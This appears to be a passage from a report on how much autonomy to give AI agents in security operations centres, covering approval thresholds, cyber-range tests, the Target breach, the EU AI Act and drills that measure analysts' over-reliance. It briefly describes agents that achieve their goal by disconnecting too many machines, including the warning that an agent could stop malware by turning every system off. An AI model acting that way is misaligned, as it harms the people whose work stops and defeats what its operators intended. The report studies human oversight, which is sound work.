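As an invented example, suppose a needless isolation costs 1 unit and a 40-minute wait costs 20. The agent should then act alone whenever an infection is more than about 5% likely. On a payroll server, a needless isolation might cost 200 units and the wait 100, which raises the threshold to 67%. The rule assumes that the analyst would always decide correctly and that the analyst's time is free. Both assumptions favour waiting, so the true thresholds are somewhat lower.

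Faster approval weakens the case for autonomy. If a night-shift analyst answers within two minutes and the wait does only 1 unit of harm, the threshold for acting on the laptop without approval rises from 5% to 50%. Two SOCs with the same agent and laptops can therefore have good reasons to give the agent different authority.

### When approval becomes a formality

Approval is worth waiting for only if the analyst catches mistakes. Microsoft's phishing trial gives a rough idea of how many they might catch. Analysts agreed with 88% of the agent's correct "malicious" verdicts and 54% of its wrong ones. Suppose an agent asks to isolate 100 computers and is right about 80 of them. If analysts approved its requests at the same rates, the result would be:

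| | Analyst approves | Analyst refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Infected computers (80) | 70 | 10 |
| Healthy computers (20) | 11 | 9 |

Requiring approval would prevent nine needless isolations, but it would also leave ten infected computers connected and delay action on the other 70. That isn't worthwhile for laptops, but it might be for servers if isolating one needlessly does more harm than failing to isolate an infected one.

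An analyst may take more care over a request to disconnect a colleague's computer than over a label on an email, and the wrongly flagged emails were hard to judge even without a verdict. The estimate still shows that a SOC can't assume approval makes an action safe, so it has to find out how many wrong requests its analysts refuse.

A high volume of requests makes the problem worse. An analyst who gets three requests a week can open the logs behind each one, but sixty in an eight-hour shift leaves eight minutes for each, even if the analyst does nothing else. Most requests will then get only a glance. The SOC would have the delay of approval without much of the protection, and its records would still name an analyst as the person who decided. Moving easily reversed actions to "act and report" leaves analysts more time to review the rest.

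### A test of agents that disconnect computers

An agent can also do more damage than the attacker. Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026), in *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, tested this on a network of 37 virtual machines, with simulated staff who sent emails and opened files. An automated attacker worked for two hours in each run. The defender could only switch a machine off or block its traffic to other parts of the network.

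The network's designers had rated each machine from 1 to 5 on data secrecy, data integrity and availability. In every 30-second step, the defender lost points equal to the secrecy and integrity ratings of each machine the attacker controlled, plus the availability rating of each machine the defender had switched off. Blocking a machine's traffic carried half the penalty of switching it off.

One agent followed a simple rule and responded to every alert that matched a step in an attack. Two others had learned by trial and error in a simulator, and one of those had met false alarms there. Five people with experience of analysing logs did the same task. These are the average costs with the simulated staff at work:

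| Defender | Damage from a wandering attacker | Disruption from the defence | Total | Total against a direct attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10,875 | 0 | 10,875 | 2,883 |
| Responds to every alert | 2,050 | 10,107 | 12,157 | 9,525 |
| Trained without false alarms | 1,815 | 12,456 | 14,270 | 13,205 |
| Trained with false alarms | 3,032 | 5,565 | 8,597 | 5,812 |
| People | 1,806 | 1,069 | 2,875 | 2,956 |

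The wandering attacker explored the network and took over many machines, while the direct one headed for the payroll machine by the fastest route. Against both, the agent that responded to every alert stopped most of the attack but disconnected so many machines that it did more harm than doing nothing. While staff were working, each type of attack step the agents watched for triggered a false alert in an average of 3.3% of the 30-second checks, or about eight times in two hours.

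Training with false alarms made an agent wait more often, in 94% of steps compared with 85% for the agent trained without them, and its total penalty was much lower. Even so, against the direct attacker, this agent would do better than no defence only if attack damage were weighted about 3.4 times as heavily.

Human defenders limited the wandering attacker's damage about as well as the aggressive agents did, with roughly a tenth of the disruption. Nyberg and colleagues conclude that people had the lowest losses overall. But against the direct attacker, people did no better than having no defender at all, and only two or three people faced each attacker. Their job was also easier than an analyst's, because they had one network to watch and no queue of other alerts.

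The experiment's design made the agents' mistakes more harmful because no defender could reconnect a machine. The harm from a mistake in the first ten minutes kept growing for the rest of the two hours. In a SOC that lets an agent act and then report, an analyst could reconnect a healthy laptop soon after the notice arrives. That would prevent much of the harm, unless the agent isolated the laptop again at the next false alert. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against automatic action that nobody reviews, but weaker evidence against automatic action that an analyst can quickly undo.

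### How security managers decide

Lohn and colleagues suggest setting an agent's autonomy by how complex an action is and how much harm an error would do, using a scale like the one for self-driving cars. In *Navigating Autonomy*, Roch, Sievers and colleagues (2024) asked 27 security experts from 23 organisations how they would decide on autonomy. Most were chief information security officers or held similar posts, with an average of 15 years' experience.

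The experts first asked whether the task suited a machine and how urgent it was. They also considered how much they trusted the system, which depended on their experience with it, whether they could see its reasons and whether a person could check its work. They then weighed the benefit of using it against the risk, meaning how likely an error was, how far the consequences would spread and whether anyone could reverse them.

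Reversibility is a valuable addition to Lohn and colleagues' two criteria, complexity and harm. Deleting a suspicious file and quarantining it (moving it somewhere it can't run) are equally simple, and either can break a program if the file was harmless. Those two criteria alone would give the system nearly the same authority to do either, but an analyst can restore a quarantined file in seconds.

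Roch and colleagues used a scale with the four levels above and a fifth, at which the system acts without reporting each action. Experts put these tasks at each level:

| Level | Examples |
|---|---|
| Recommend | Summaries for risk assessments, first drafts of policies |
| Act after approval | Isolating machines and installing patches in a major incident |
| Act unless vetoed | Actions with wide or lasting consequences, without clear examples |
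| Act and report | Configuring firewalls, automated attacks on the organisation's own systems to find weaknesses |
| Act without reporting | Continuous monitoring, assigning and checking users' access rights |

Isolation is hard to classify. The experts wanted approval for actions that were not urgent but could have serious consequences, and would let a system act alone when time was short and someone could undo the result. Isolating a laptop during a ransomware attack is urgent and can be undone. One manager said that ransomware sometimes goes from the first infection to a full outbreak in less than an hour, but also had little trust in systems that act alone, for fear of "unnecessary damage". Both concerns are reasonable, and a rule can address them both by treating laptops and servers differently instead of covering all isolation in the same way.

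The scale seems to give the system too much autonomy over access rights, because at this level it doesn't report what it did. Someone who wrongly loses access will complain, but nobody will complain if an attacker tricks the system into granting access.

The experts had trouble applying the veto level, perhaps because they didn't know how long the analyst would have to object or whether anyone would be on duty. The interviews took place between November 2023 and January 2024, when using AI for everyday tasks was still hypothetical for most of them. The study is good evidence of what managers consider, but weaker evidence of where they would set the levels now.

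### Levels for common actions

The table below combines these criteria. The levels are a judgement for an ordinary office network with an analyst on duty and an agent that has a good record on the type of alert in question.

| Action | Speed needed | Harm if wrong | Ease of reversal | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine a file on a laptop | Minutes | One program may stop working | Easy | Act and report |
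| Isolate an employee's laptop | Minutes | One person can't work | Easy | Act and report |
| Disable an administrator's account | Minutes | May lock out the people who respond to the attack | Easy, if another administrator is available | Act unless vetoed within ten minutes |
| Isolate a payroll or production server | Minutes to hours | Work stops across the organisation | Easy to reconnect, but lost work stays lost | Act after approval |
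| Wipe a computer | Hours to days | Destroys files and evidence | Impossible without a backup | Act after approval |
| Grant someone new access rights | Rarely urgent | May let an intruder in | Poor, since the intruder may already have used them | Recommend |

A poor record should lower the system's level of autonomy. The fictional triage agent in the handover record raised 31 false alarms about tunnelling services in four weeks and no true ones. If a SOC had let it isolate a laptop for each of those alerts, it would have disconnected about one innocent person a day.

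A SOC with nobody on duty at night might let the system act on the server during those hours unless someone vetoes the action, instead of requiring approval first, but only when two independent detectors agree. Lohn and colleagues ask whether exceptional circumstances could justify temporarily giving a system more autonomy. If so, the SOC should write down beforehand what counts as exceptional and when the extra authority ends, because both are hard for an analyst to decide during an attack.

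An attacker who learns the rules can also exploit them. If certain traffic makes an agent isolate a laptop, an intruder can fake that traffic from fifty laptops and shut down an office. A cap limits the damage. For example, the agent might isolate up to five laptops an hour on its own and need approval for any more. But real ransomware can also hit fifty laptops at once, and the cap would then delay the response when speed matters most. To shorten that delay, the agent should ask the analyst to approve the remaining 45 in a single request.

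Lohn and colleagues' interviewees also named auditability, directability and observability as requirements at every level. For auditability, the agent's log of an isolation should include the alert, the evidence and the rule that allowed it to act alone. Directability means operators can redirect the agent or shut it down, so the control has to be on a machine the agent can't isolate. Observability means operators can see what is happening and how well the system is doing. An analyst who gets one notice per laptop may not realise that the agent has isolated a whole department, so the screen also needs a running total of isolated laptops.

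An agent's goal needs as much care as its permissions. Lohn and colleagues warn that an agent told only to keep malware off all systems could succeed by turning them all off. Nyberg and colleagues trained an agent without false alarms, and it behaved somewhat like this, keeping damage from attacks low but causing more disruption than any other defender.

### The Target breach

Target, the retailer whose SOC did not act on an alert in 2013, had software that could have acted without it. The Senate Commerce Committee's *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), which the majority's staff compiled from press reports and expert analyses, gives this sequence:

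| Date in 2013 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 November | Attackers enter the network, reportedly with a refrigeration contractor's stolen password |
| 15–30 November | They install malware that copies card details on most of the tills |
| About 28 November | Symantec's antivirus software detects suspicious behaviour on a server |
| 30 November | FireEye's detector raises urgent alerts as the attackers install malware on the same server to send the data out |
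| 2–3 December | The attackers install two updated versions, FireEye raises more alerts, and data starts to leave |
| 12 December | The US Justice Department warns Target |
| 15 December | Target removes most of the malware |

The attackers who breached Target took details of 40 million cards and 70 million other customer records. FireEye's product could delete malware automatically, but Target had reportedly switched this function off. MPR News' *How Target blew the data breach* (2014) attributes this claim to Bloomberg Businessweek, which cited two people who had audited the product's performance after the breach.

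Two security experts said in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Target knew of data breach Nov. 30, but declined to act* that the vast majority of FireEye's customers, like Target, switched automatic deletion off. The product sometimes mistook harmless data for malware, which could halt people's email and web traffic. The alerts had the generic name "malware.binary", and the experts thought Target probably received hundreds of them every day. If there were 200 a day and one real attack a year, the software would respond to about 73,000 alerts for each attack. Even a very costly breach might not justify that many deletions. Some specialists also told the Star Tribune that security staff like to examine threats themselves, which they can't do once the software has deleted the file.

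The argument against Target's choice is that it left the decision to delete the malware to its staff, who then didn't act. A security chief at the aircraft maker Bombardier, which also used FireEye, told Businessweek that security teams typically want to make the last decision themselves, but warned that they then have to find and clean infected computers quickly. Target had about two days between the first FireEye alerts and the first loss of data, and another ten before the Justice Department's warning. An analyst who took a whole day to approve the deletion would still have acted before any data was lost.

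Businessweek suggested that automatic deletion could have stopped the breach without any human action. That is possible, since FireEye detected each new version of the malware. But the attackers were still inside the network, had other malware on most of the tills, and had already installed several versions on the server, so they might have responded to deletion by trying another way to get the data out. Deletion would at least have delayed them, and repeated deletions on one server might have attracted more attention than repeated alerts.

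Whether a veto would have helped depends on what happened in Minneapolis, and accounts differ. According to the Senate staff, the security team didn't react to the alarms. Target's spokeswoman said the team had evaluated the activity and decided that it "did not warrant immediate follow up". If nobody looked, the software would have gone ahead with the deletion when the time for a veto ran out. If an analyst looked and thought the alarm was false, they would probably have vetoed the deletion.

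A narrower rule could have avoided most of the objections. For example, if two independent products flag the same server within three days, the software might quarantine the file and block the server's outgoing traffic unless an analyst objects within an hour. Alerts from Symantec and FireEye would have met that condition on 30 November. Quarantine keeps the evidence, and far fewer than 200 alerts a day would meet the condition. Such a rule is easy to write in hindsight, so a SOC should first run it on a year of old alerts and count how often it would have disconnected a healthy server.

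In the 3CX case ten years later, SentinelOne's automatic quarantine gave customers more time, but they still had to decide whether the detector was right.

### Experiments with people and agents together

Most experiments compare people with agents or test agents alone. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) criticizes research on hacking contests for mostly measuring what AI can do in isolation. A SOC choosing between requiring approval and allowing a veto needs to know how well people and agents perform together under each, and very few studies come close to testing this.

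*Evaluation of an Autonomous Intelligent Cyberdefense Agent at NATO Cyber Coalition Exercise*, by Blakely, Billings and colleagues, describes a 2022 exercise in Estonia in which six teams each monitored a simulated power grid while trying to stop the others from meeting their objectives. Three of the teams, chosen at random, had a prototype defence agent. With so few teams, the exercise could show whether people could work with the agent, but it could hardly show whether the agent helped. Even if every team with the agent had beaten every team without it, chance alone would produce that result one time in 20.

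Cleotilde Gonzalez's group at Carnegie Mellon University has built games for this research. *Learning About Simulated Adversaries from Human Defenders using Interactive Cyber-Defense Games* (Prebot, Du and Gonzalez, 2023) studies people who defended a network against simulated attackers. *Turing-like Experiment in a Cyber Defense Game* (2024) compares people with a model that chooses actions by recalling how similar situations turned out. The people and the model defended the same simulated network against two kinds of attacker and made similar decisions. Such a model could stand in for a person in early tests of teams that combine people and AI systems, which would be cheaper than recruiting analysts. But it would be a poor source of second opinions if it tended to make the same mistakes as the person.

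*Bounded Reasoning* (2026) adds AI advice to a game of this kind. Eighty online workers each played 40 rounds on a network of six nodes, and half saw an AI model's estimates of where the attacker would go next. The workers made every final choice in both groups, so the game tests the lowest level of AI authority. Letting the model act in some rounds, with and without a human veto, would test the other levels.

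Dstl, the British defence ministry's laboratory, funded the Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence programme from 2022 to 2025. *Realising the potential of autonomous cyber defence* (Frazer-Nash, 2025) reports that the programme built prototypes in which people and agents work together, and evaluated them with military users. The aim was to explore how different levels of autonomy could build trust and encourage adoption. This summary by Frazer-Nash, the engineering company that led the work, gives no results or number of participants.

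Trust and adoption are risky goals on their own, because users can come to trust a system that doesn't deserve it. A poster from the programme, *Can We Trust Autonomous Cyber Defence for Military Systems?* (Revell, 2023), describes a team that built a clear, easy-to-use interface for a model for detecting malicious insiders, but the model was poor at recognising them. The poster also reports another team's lesson that evaluators need to judge an agent's performance separately from its explanations. Similarly, a trial of autonomy levels should measure how often users stopped wrong actions and how often they stopped right ones, and separately record whether they would use the system again.

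### How much authority SOCs give in practice

In 2023 Lohn and colleagues found that nobody had deployed an autonomous cyber defence system in operations, by which they meant an agent that acts across a whole network to prevent, interrupt and recover from attacks. Software that took a single action automatically was already common. FireEye's could delete malware in 2013, and SentinelOne's was quarantining files three months before Lohn's report came out.

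As of late 2026, language-model agents investigate alerts in many SOCs and close some without showing them to anyone. Some also respond to attacks within limits that the customer sets. Agents with a broader remit are still in test networks. Nyberg and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that their approach was far from practical for a real organisation, mainly because it was so sensitive to false alerts.

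Figures on delegation come mostly from companies that sell the agents. ITPro's *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC* reports a survey by one of them, Dropzone AI:

| Finding | Share |
|---|---|
| Respondents who use AI for autonomous investigations | 39% |
| Respondents who want AI that investigates from start to finish alone | 23% |
| Respondents who want the same with human approval | 22% |
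| Respondents who worry about wrong investigations or actions by AI | 25% |
| Alerts that nobody investigates or validates | 55% |

An "autonomous investigation" may end in a report that an analyst reads, so the 39% figure doesn't measure how many SOCs let AI close alerts or isolate computers. Dropzone's own agent can read data but can't change anything. The article doesn't give the number of respondents or the company's method for choosing them.

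Another supplier, Exaforce, makes a stronger claim in the Help Net Security opinion piece *I underestimated how fast security teams would trust AI to act*. Exaforce says most successful customers start with an agent that recommends actions for approval, then let it act alone within set limits on types of alert where it has been accurate. That order is sensible, and the experts whom Roch and colleagues interviewed described much the same plan. But the one customer named in the piece uses the product to triage and investigate alerts, and the reported benefits are faster investigations and saved staff time. The piece has no example of an agent isolating a computer or disabling an account.

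Agents with more authority also create work. *Symbiotic Human–AI Collaboration for Augmented Cybersecurity Operations* lists 29 functions of a SOC and proposes a thirtieth, overseeing the agents. Somebody has to read the notices from "act and report", reconnect healthy laptops and review the limits. If a SOC counts the hours an agent saves but gives nobody time for this work, the agent's actions will in practice go unreviewed. The SOC also needs a rule for withdrawing authority after a serious error.

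### The EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires suppliers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. It names automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output too much or without thinking, and requires that overseers be able to stay aware of it. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output and stop the system. The Act ties the strength of these measures to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. It doesn't generally require a person to approve each action, so "act and report" could comply if operators can understand, reverse and stop what the agent does.

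Most SOC tools probably fall outside Article 14 of the EU AI Act, because the Act doesn't class them as high-risk. AI systems that serve as safety components of critical infrastructure, such as electricity and water supply, are high-risk, but under recital 55 a component intended solely for cybersecurity doesn't count as a safety component. Recitals guide how the law is interpreted but don't create rules of their own. And because of the word "solely", an agent that both blocks intruders and controls the pressure in a water network might still be high-risk.

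A security tool could also count as high-risk under another part of the Act, which covers systems that monitor and evaluate employees' behaviour. A product that scores staff as possible insider threats might fall under it, but one that isolates infected laptops probably wouldn't.

The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the date these duties would start to apply to both groups of systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest, so a supplier whose product might be high-risk needs to check which date now applies.

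## Measuring whether operators rely on the system appropriately

A SOC can easily measure how often analysts agree with the system and how much they say they trust it, but neither measure shows whether analysts catch the system's mistakes.

### Two teams with the same agreement rate

Suppose two teams each judge the same 1,000 alerts with help from a system that labels every alert malicious or benign. The system is right about 900 alerts and wrong about 100. (The numbers are invented.)

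| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong verdicts followed, of 100 | 10 | 90 |
| Right verdicts rejected, of 900 | 10 | 90 |
| Agreement with the system | 90% | 90% |
| Over-reliance | 10% | 90% |
| Under-reliance | 1.1% | 10% |
| Correct decisions | 98% | 82% |

Over-reliance is the chance that operators follow the system given that it is wrong. Under-reliance is the chance that they reject its verdict given that it is right:

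over-reliance = wrong verdicts followed / all wrong verdicts

under-reliance = right verdicts rejected / all right verdicts

*Calibrated Trust in AI for Security Operations*, a conceptual framework from 2025, suggests tracking how often analysts override the system and why. The override rate is useful only if somebody also finds out whether the analysts or the system were right. For example, two teams could each override 10% of the system's verdicts. Team A is right in nine out of ten of its overrides, while Team B overrides correct and incorrect verdicts at the same rate and would make fewer mistakes if it accepted them all.

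A single score for "appropriate reliance" can mislead. In the *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) experiment, explanations raised the overall score by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without them (40.0%), so the gain came from accepting right advice more often. A SOC should calculate over-reliance separately for each verdict, because accepting a wrong "benign" verdict means missing an attack, while accepting a wrong "malicious" one usually wastes time.

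Questionnaires measure people's impressions of a system. Jian, Bisantz and Drury published a widely used one in 2000, and *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) reprints a version of its twelve items. People rate statements such as "I am wary of the automated decision aid" and "I can trust the automated decision aid". Two items cover whether the aid is dependable and reliable, but nobody compares the answers with the aid's actual mistakes, so Team B could sincerely give the system the highest ratings.

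In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), self-reported reliance accounted for only about 18% of the variation in how often people followed the AI's advice. People who used the underlying evidence more reported relying on the AI less. In a security operations center, a rising trust score could therefore mean analysts are opening fewer logs.

### What operators would have done alone

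An analyst who follows a wrong verdict might have made the same mistake without it. Suppose that without the system, each team would misjudge 20 of the 100 alerts that the system gets wrong and 130 of the 900 that it gets right, for an accuracy of 85%. The system's wrong verdicts then add 70 mistakes for Team B and its right ones prevent 40, so the team makes 30 more mistakes with the system than without it. Team A makes 130 fewer. Likewise, in Microsoft's phishing trial, the effect of a wrong "not malicious" verdict is the difference between the two groups' miss rates.

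In *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024) use this baseline to define over-reliance, which occurs when people follow advice on a problem they would have solved better on their own.

Researchers usually get the baseline by asking people to decide, showing them the AI's answer and letting them change their minds. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments, and 20 of them used this method. Only cases where the first judgement differs from the AI's answer are informative. As *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) explains, if the two already match, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI. The remaining cases give two measures:

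- **Relative AI reliance:** when the person was wrong at first and the AI was right, how often the person switched.
- **Relative self-reliance:** when the person was right at first and the AI was wrong, how often the person kept their answer.

Having analysts decide before they see the system's verdict is a form of cognitive forcing, which reduced over-reliance in the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues. A SOC that measures over-reliance this way will therefore probably get a lower figure than it would in everyday work. It can avoid this by giving the same alerts, at random, to other analysts who don't see the system's verdicts. This takes more analysts' time, but those who do see the verdicts can work as usual.

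### Planting known errors in the queue

To calculate over-reliance, a SOC has to know which of the system's verdicts were wrong, but it rarely finds out in ordinary work. It can solve this by planting wrong verdicts itself.

Airports have long done something similar. Software projects X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs onto images of passengers' bags and records whether security officers (screeners) notice them. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.2 million of these projections, shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. About 2.9% of bags had a projection. When a screener reported a threat, the screen showed at once whether it was a projection. If it was, the screener checked the bag again without it.

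Hunter and colleagues propose a version for AI advice, which they call a reliance drill, in which someone secretly puts a mistake into the AI's output to see whether the user rejects it. They describe the procedure but haven't tested it. A SOC would have to adapt it in several ways.

The best test cases are the system's own past mistakes, for example from its silent trial. If there are too few, the SOC can reverse the system's verdict on a real attack and add a justification to match, as Bono did in the phishing trial. The cases should cover the main types of alert and include both missed attacks and false alarms. A few analysts should first judge them without seeing a verdict. If they all miss an attack, that case is too hard to use for measuring reliance.

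Planted cases also tend to be easier than real ones. Screeners in an earlier study thought about a third of the projected images looked unrealistic. At the airport Buser and colleagues studied, screeners caught 79% of the real prohibited items that testers tried to smuggle through, a lower rate than for projected images. A SOC should therefore expect its real miss rate to be higher than the one it measures with planted cases.

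**Protecting live operations.** Nobody should change the verdict on a live alert for a test. The SOC can instead copy an old incident, give it new times and names, and load matching records into the SIEM so that the analyst's searches find them. The affected laptop should exist only for the test, so that isolating it harms nobody. A shift leader should know the schedule and be able to suspend the test during a real incident. The planted records should carry labels hidden from the analyst, so that nobody later counts the records as attacks or trains a model on them. For systems where any confusion could be dangerous, Hunter and colleagues recommend a separate training environment, even though people may behave differently there.

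In security, a drill can also give analysts a new reason to dismiss a real attack, because they may think it is probably the test. The SOC should tell them to respond to every alert as real, and count a planted attack as caught only if they respond to it that way.

**Debriefing.** Analysts should know that tests happen, but not when. As soon as an analyst closes a planted alert, somebody should explain the test, show the evidence that revealed the error and restate the system's actual error rate. Hunter and colleagues warn that people may otherwise become anxious, reject good advice, or turn to AI tools that nobody monitors. If under-reliance rises after a round of tests, analysts have become too distrustful of the system.

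### How many errors to plant

Suppose a SOC expects analysts to miss about 30% of planted errors and wants to know the true rate to within 10 percentage points. With 95% confidence, the number of independent trials it needs is

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / margin² = 3.84 × 0.30 × 0.70 / 0.10² ≈ 81

About 80 trials are enough to distinguish a miss rate of 30% from one of 15% or 45%, but not from one of 25%. A margin of error of 5 points would require more than 320 trials.

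Ten analysts who each handle 50 alerts a shift see 500 alerts a day. If one alert in 100 contains a planted error, they will see 80 planted errors in 16 days. Hunter and colleagues' example, which is about doctors' emails, uses a rate of one in 1,000, and at that rate the analysts would need 160 days. A higher rate takes less time but makes the system look worse than it is.

Trials by the same person are not independent, because a careful analyst tends to be careful every time. If each analyst has m trials, and ρ is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between analysts, then

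effective number of trials = total trials / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

With ρ at 0.2, eighty trials spread over ten analysts are worth about 33 independent ones, and the margin grows from 10 points to about 16. Eighty trials on a single analyst are worth fewer than five. This correction applies when a SOC or a supplier wants to predict how other analysts will behave. If a SOC only wants to know about its ten current analysts, eighty trials spread evenly among them are enough, as long as the cases vary, because showing everyone the same four planted emails would mostly measure how analysts respond to those four.

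Comparing individual analysts takes far more trials. Buser and colleagues measured reliability, the share of the differences between screeners' scores that reflects real differences in performance. On average, each screener needed 125 projections for a reliability of 0.7, enough for comparing groups. The researchers recommend at least 0.8 before a score has consequences for the person, which took 214 projections. An analyst who gets one planted error every second shift would need about two years to reach 214. Drill results are therefore better for finding faults in the interface or the training than for grading analysts. They can still indicate real performance, since screeners who caught more projections also did better in about 1,200 covert tests. The odds of passing rose by nearly half for each standard deviation increase in projection detection.

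### Wording and runs of confident alerts

In *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences*, Malamas and Koutras (2026) put deliberately misleading alerts into a simulated SOC queue. An AI tool recommended a priority and severity for each alert, with a short explanation. Participants accepted recommendations more often when the wording was assertive than when it was hedged, and they moved towards accepting everything more quickly after long runs of high-confidence recommendations. Some participants grew steadily more reliant on the tool and spent less time on each alert. Others met a misleading recommendation early and kept checking and overriding the tool even after it improved.

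These findings are plausible, but the paper doesn't give the number of participants, effect sizes or significance tests, so readers can't tell whether assertive wording raised acceptance by two points or by forty. Not all the participants were SOC analysts.

The design also makes the causes hard to separate. Every participant saw the same alerts in the same order, yet the paper compares people "exposed to an early misleading" recommendation with the rest. If everyone saw that recommendation, the sceptical group may be the people who noticed the mistake, and they may have been more careful from the start. The effect of wording is also hard to isolate, because the alerts with assertive explanations may have been the clearer ones. The paper reports how often people accepted recommendations without separating correct recommendations from incorrect ones, so more acceptance could mean better or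 worse decisions. A stronger test would show each alert with assertive wording to a random half of the analysts and with hedged wording to the other half, then calculate over-reliance and under-reliance for each wording.

### From the laboratory to the SOC

Many of the experiments on over-reliance used online workers on unfamiliar tasks. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of their 22 studies tested novices. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, asked whether this explains why some studies find automation bias and others don't. They count nine studies that found it and four that didn't:

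| Participants and task | Result |
|---|---|
| Online workers, on tasks in which they had no stake (5 studies) | Automation bias |
| People with knowledge of the field, on tasks unlike their work (2 studies) | Automation bias |
| Experts, on tasks from their own work (3 studies) | Much weaker automation bias |
| Experts, on tasks from their own work (4 studies) | No automation bias |

The first three rows add up to ten studies, not nine, so the exact counts are unreliable, but the pattern is clear. Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that online workers have little reason to review advice properly. Experts also know more, so they are better at recognising mistakes, and the survey can't separate motivation from knowledge. The difference matters in a SOC because analysts may be well motivated and still know very little about the device or cloud service behind a particular alert.

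Doing a task professionally does not guarantee that someone will rely on an AI system appropriately. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were right, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82% when the suggestion was right to 46% when it was wrong, and inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

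In the other experiment, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases. All had taken a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Those who received flawed advice on three of the cases scored 73%, compared with 85% for those whose advice had no planted errors. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice was worse than none.

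Laboratory figures therefore poorly estimate how often analysts will follow a wrong verdict. Online workers may well follow wrong verdicts more often than experienced analysts would on familiar alerts, but the phishing trial, which tested professionals on emails, still found a large effect. Experiments are more useful for deciding which designs to test locally. For example, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports that 72 physicians scored 7.6 points higher if they saw the AI's general accuracy and a colour-coded rating for each case. A SOC could test a similar display with its own planted errors.

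### Comparing the pair with the better of the two

Even if an analyst and a system make better decisions together than the analyst does alone, the system might do better still by itself. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and both together. Their measure, Hedges' g, is the difference in performance in standard deviations, with a correction for small samples:

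| Comparison | Average difference (g) |
|---|---|
| Pair against people alone | +0.64 |
| Pair against the better of the two | −0.23 |
| The same, for decision tasks | −0.27 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 |

One set of experiments helps explain the last two rows. When judging whether hotel reviews were fake, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73% and people with the AI's help 69%. On bird pictures, the AI was also right 73% of the time, but people reached 81% alone and 90% with its help. Vaccaro and colleagues found that the person made the final decision in over 95% of the systems they analysed. They suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to overrule the AI.

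The pattern has held for newer models. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI. Pairs did better than people alone (+0.53) but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (−0.35), although only 171 of the 1,955 results allowed the second comparison. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some of the extracted figures may be wrong. Pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. This association may have other causes, but it fits what happened at the university, where analysts supplied facts about tunnels that the Companion couldn't look up.

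A SOC can make the same comparison by testing analysts alone, the system alone, and both together on one set of alerts. In the invented example, the system alone is right 90% of the time and each team alone is right 85% of the time. Working with the system, Team A reaches 98%, which is higher than either score alone, while Team B drops to 82%, which is lower than either.

A result like Team B's is a reason to change how the work is divided, but accuracy alone shouldn't decide it. A pair that makes more mistakes overall can still be the better choice if it misses fewer attacks. The SOC should therefore add up the harm from each option's mistakes, using the share of attacks in its real queue.

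### Detecting the loss of unaided skill

Analysts who let an agent do their lookups may become worse at investigating without it. The most discussed evidence comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors before and after their clinics introduced AI for colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel. When working without the AI, the doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancer, in 28.4% of examinations before the introduction and 22.4% after.

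The fall in how often doctors found adenomas may not reflect a loss of skill. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) notes that the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection rates, and that the number of adenomas found per examination did not fall significantly. A SOC that compared its analysts' results from year to year would have the same difficulty, since the attacks, the network and the staff all change.

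A better test uses old alerts with known answers, which the SOC divides into two sets of similar difficulty. Half of the analysts judge set 1 before the system arrives and set 2 six months later, both times without the system. The rest judge the sets in the opposite order. If the SOC can introduce the system to a random half of its analysts first, the scores of analysts who don't have it yet will show how much scores would have changed anyway. The SOC needs about 290 independent judgements before the system arrives and 290 after to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 80% correct to 70%. Comparing each analyst with their own earlier score reduces that number somewhat.

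The test should score different skills separately. *Toss If Perishable* (2026), an ethnographic study of SOC training, notes that analysts can lose skill with a tool when they stop using it, for example after moving to another SOC. Forgetting a SIEM's query language matters mainly when the agent is unavailable, and a short course can probably restore it. Forgetting which records would settle a case is more serious, because analysts need that knowledge to notice when the agent has skipped a lookup. New analysts may never have learned it, so the SOC should compare them with earlier recruits at the same stage.

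Skill loss can also distort the measurement of over-reliance. Team B follows 90 of the system's 100 wrong verdicts. Working alone, the team originally misjudged 20 of those 100 alerts, so the system added 70 mistakes. If the team's skill declines until it would misjudge 60 of them alone, the same calculation gives only 30 added mistakes. Over-reliance would seem to have fallen by more than half, although the team still follows just as many wrong verdicts. A SOC should therefore keep the baseline from before it adopted the system and report it next to the new one.

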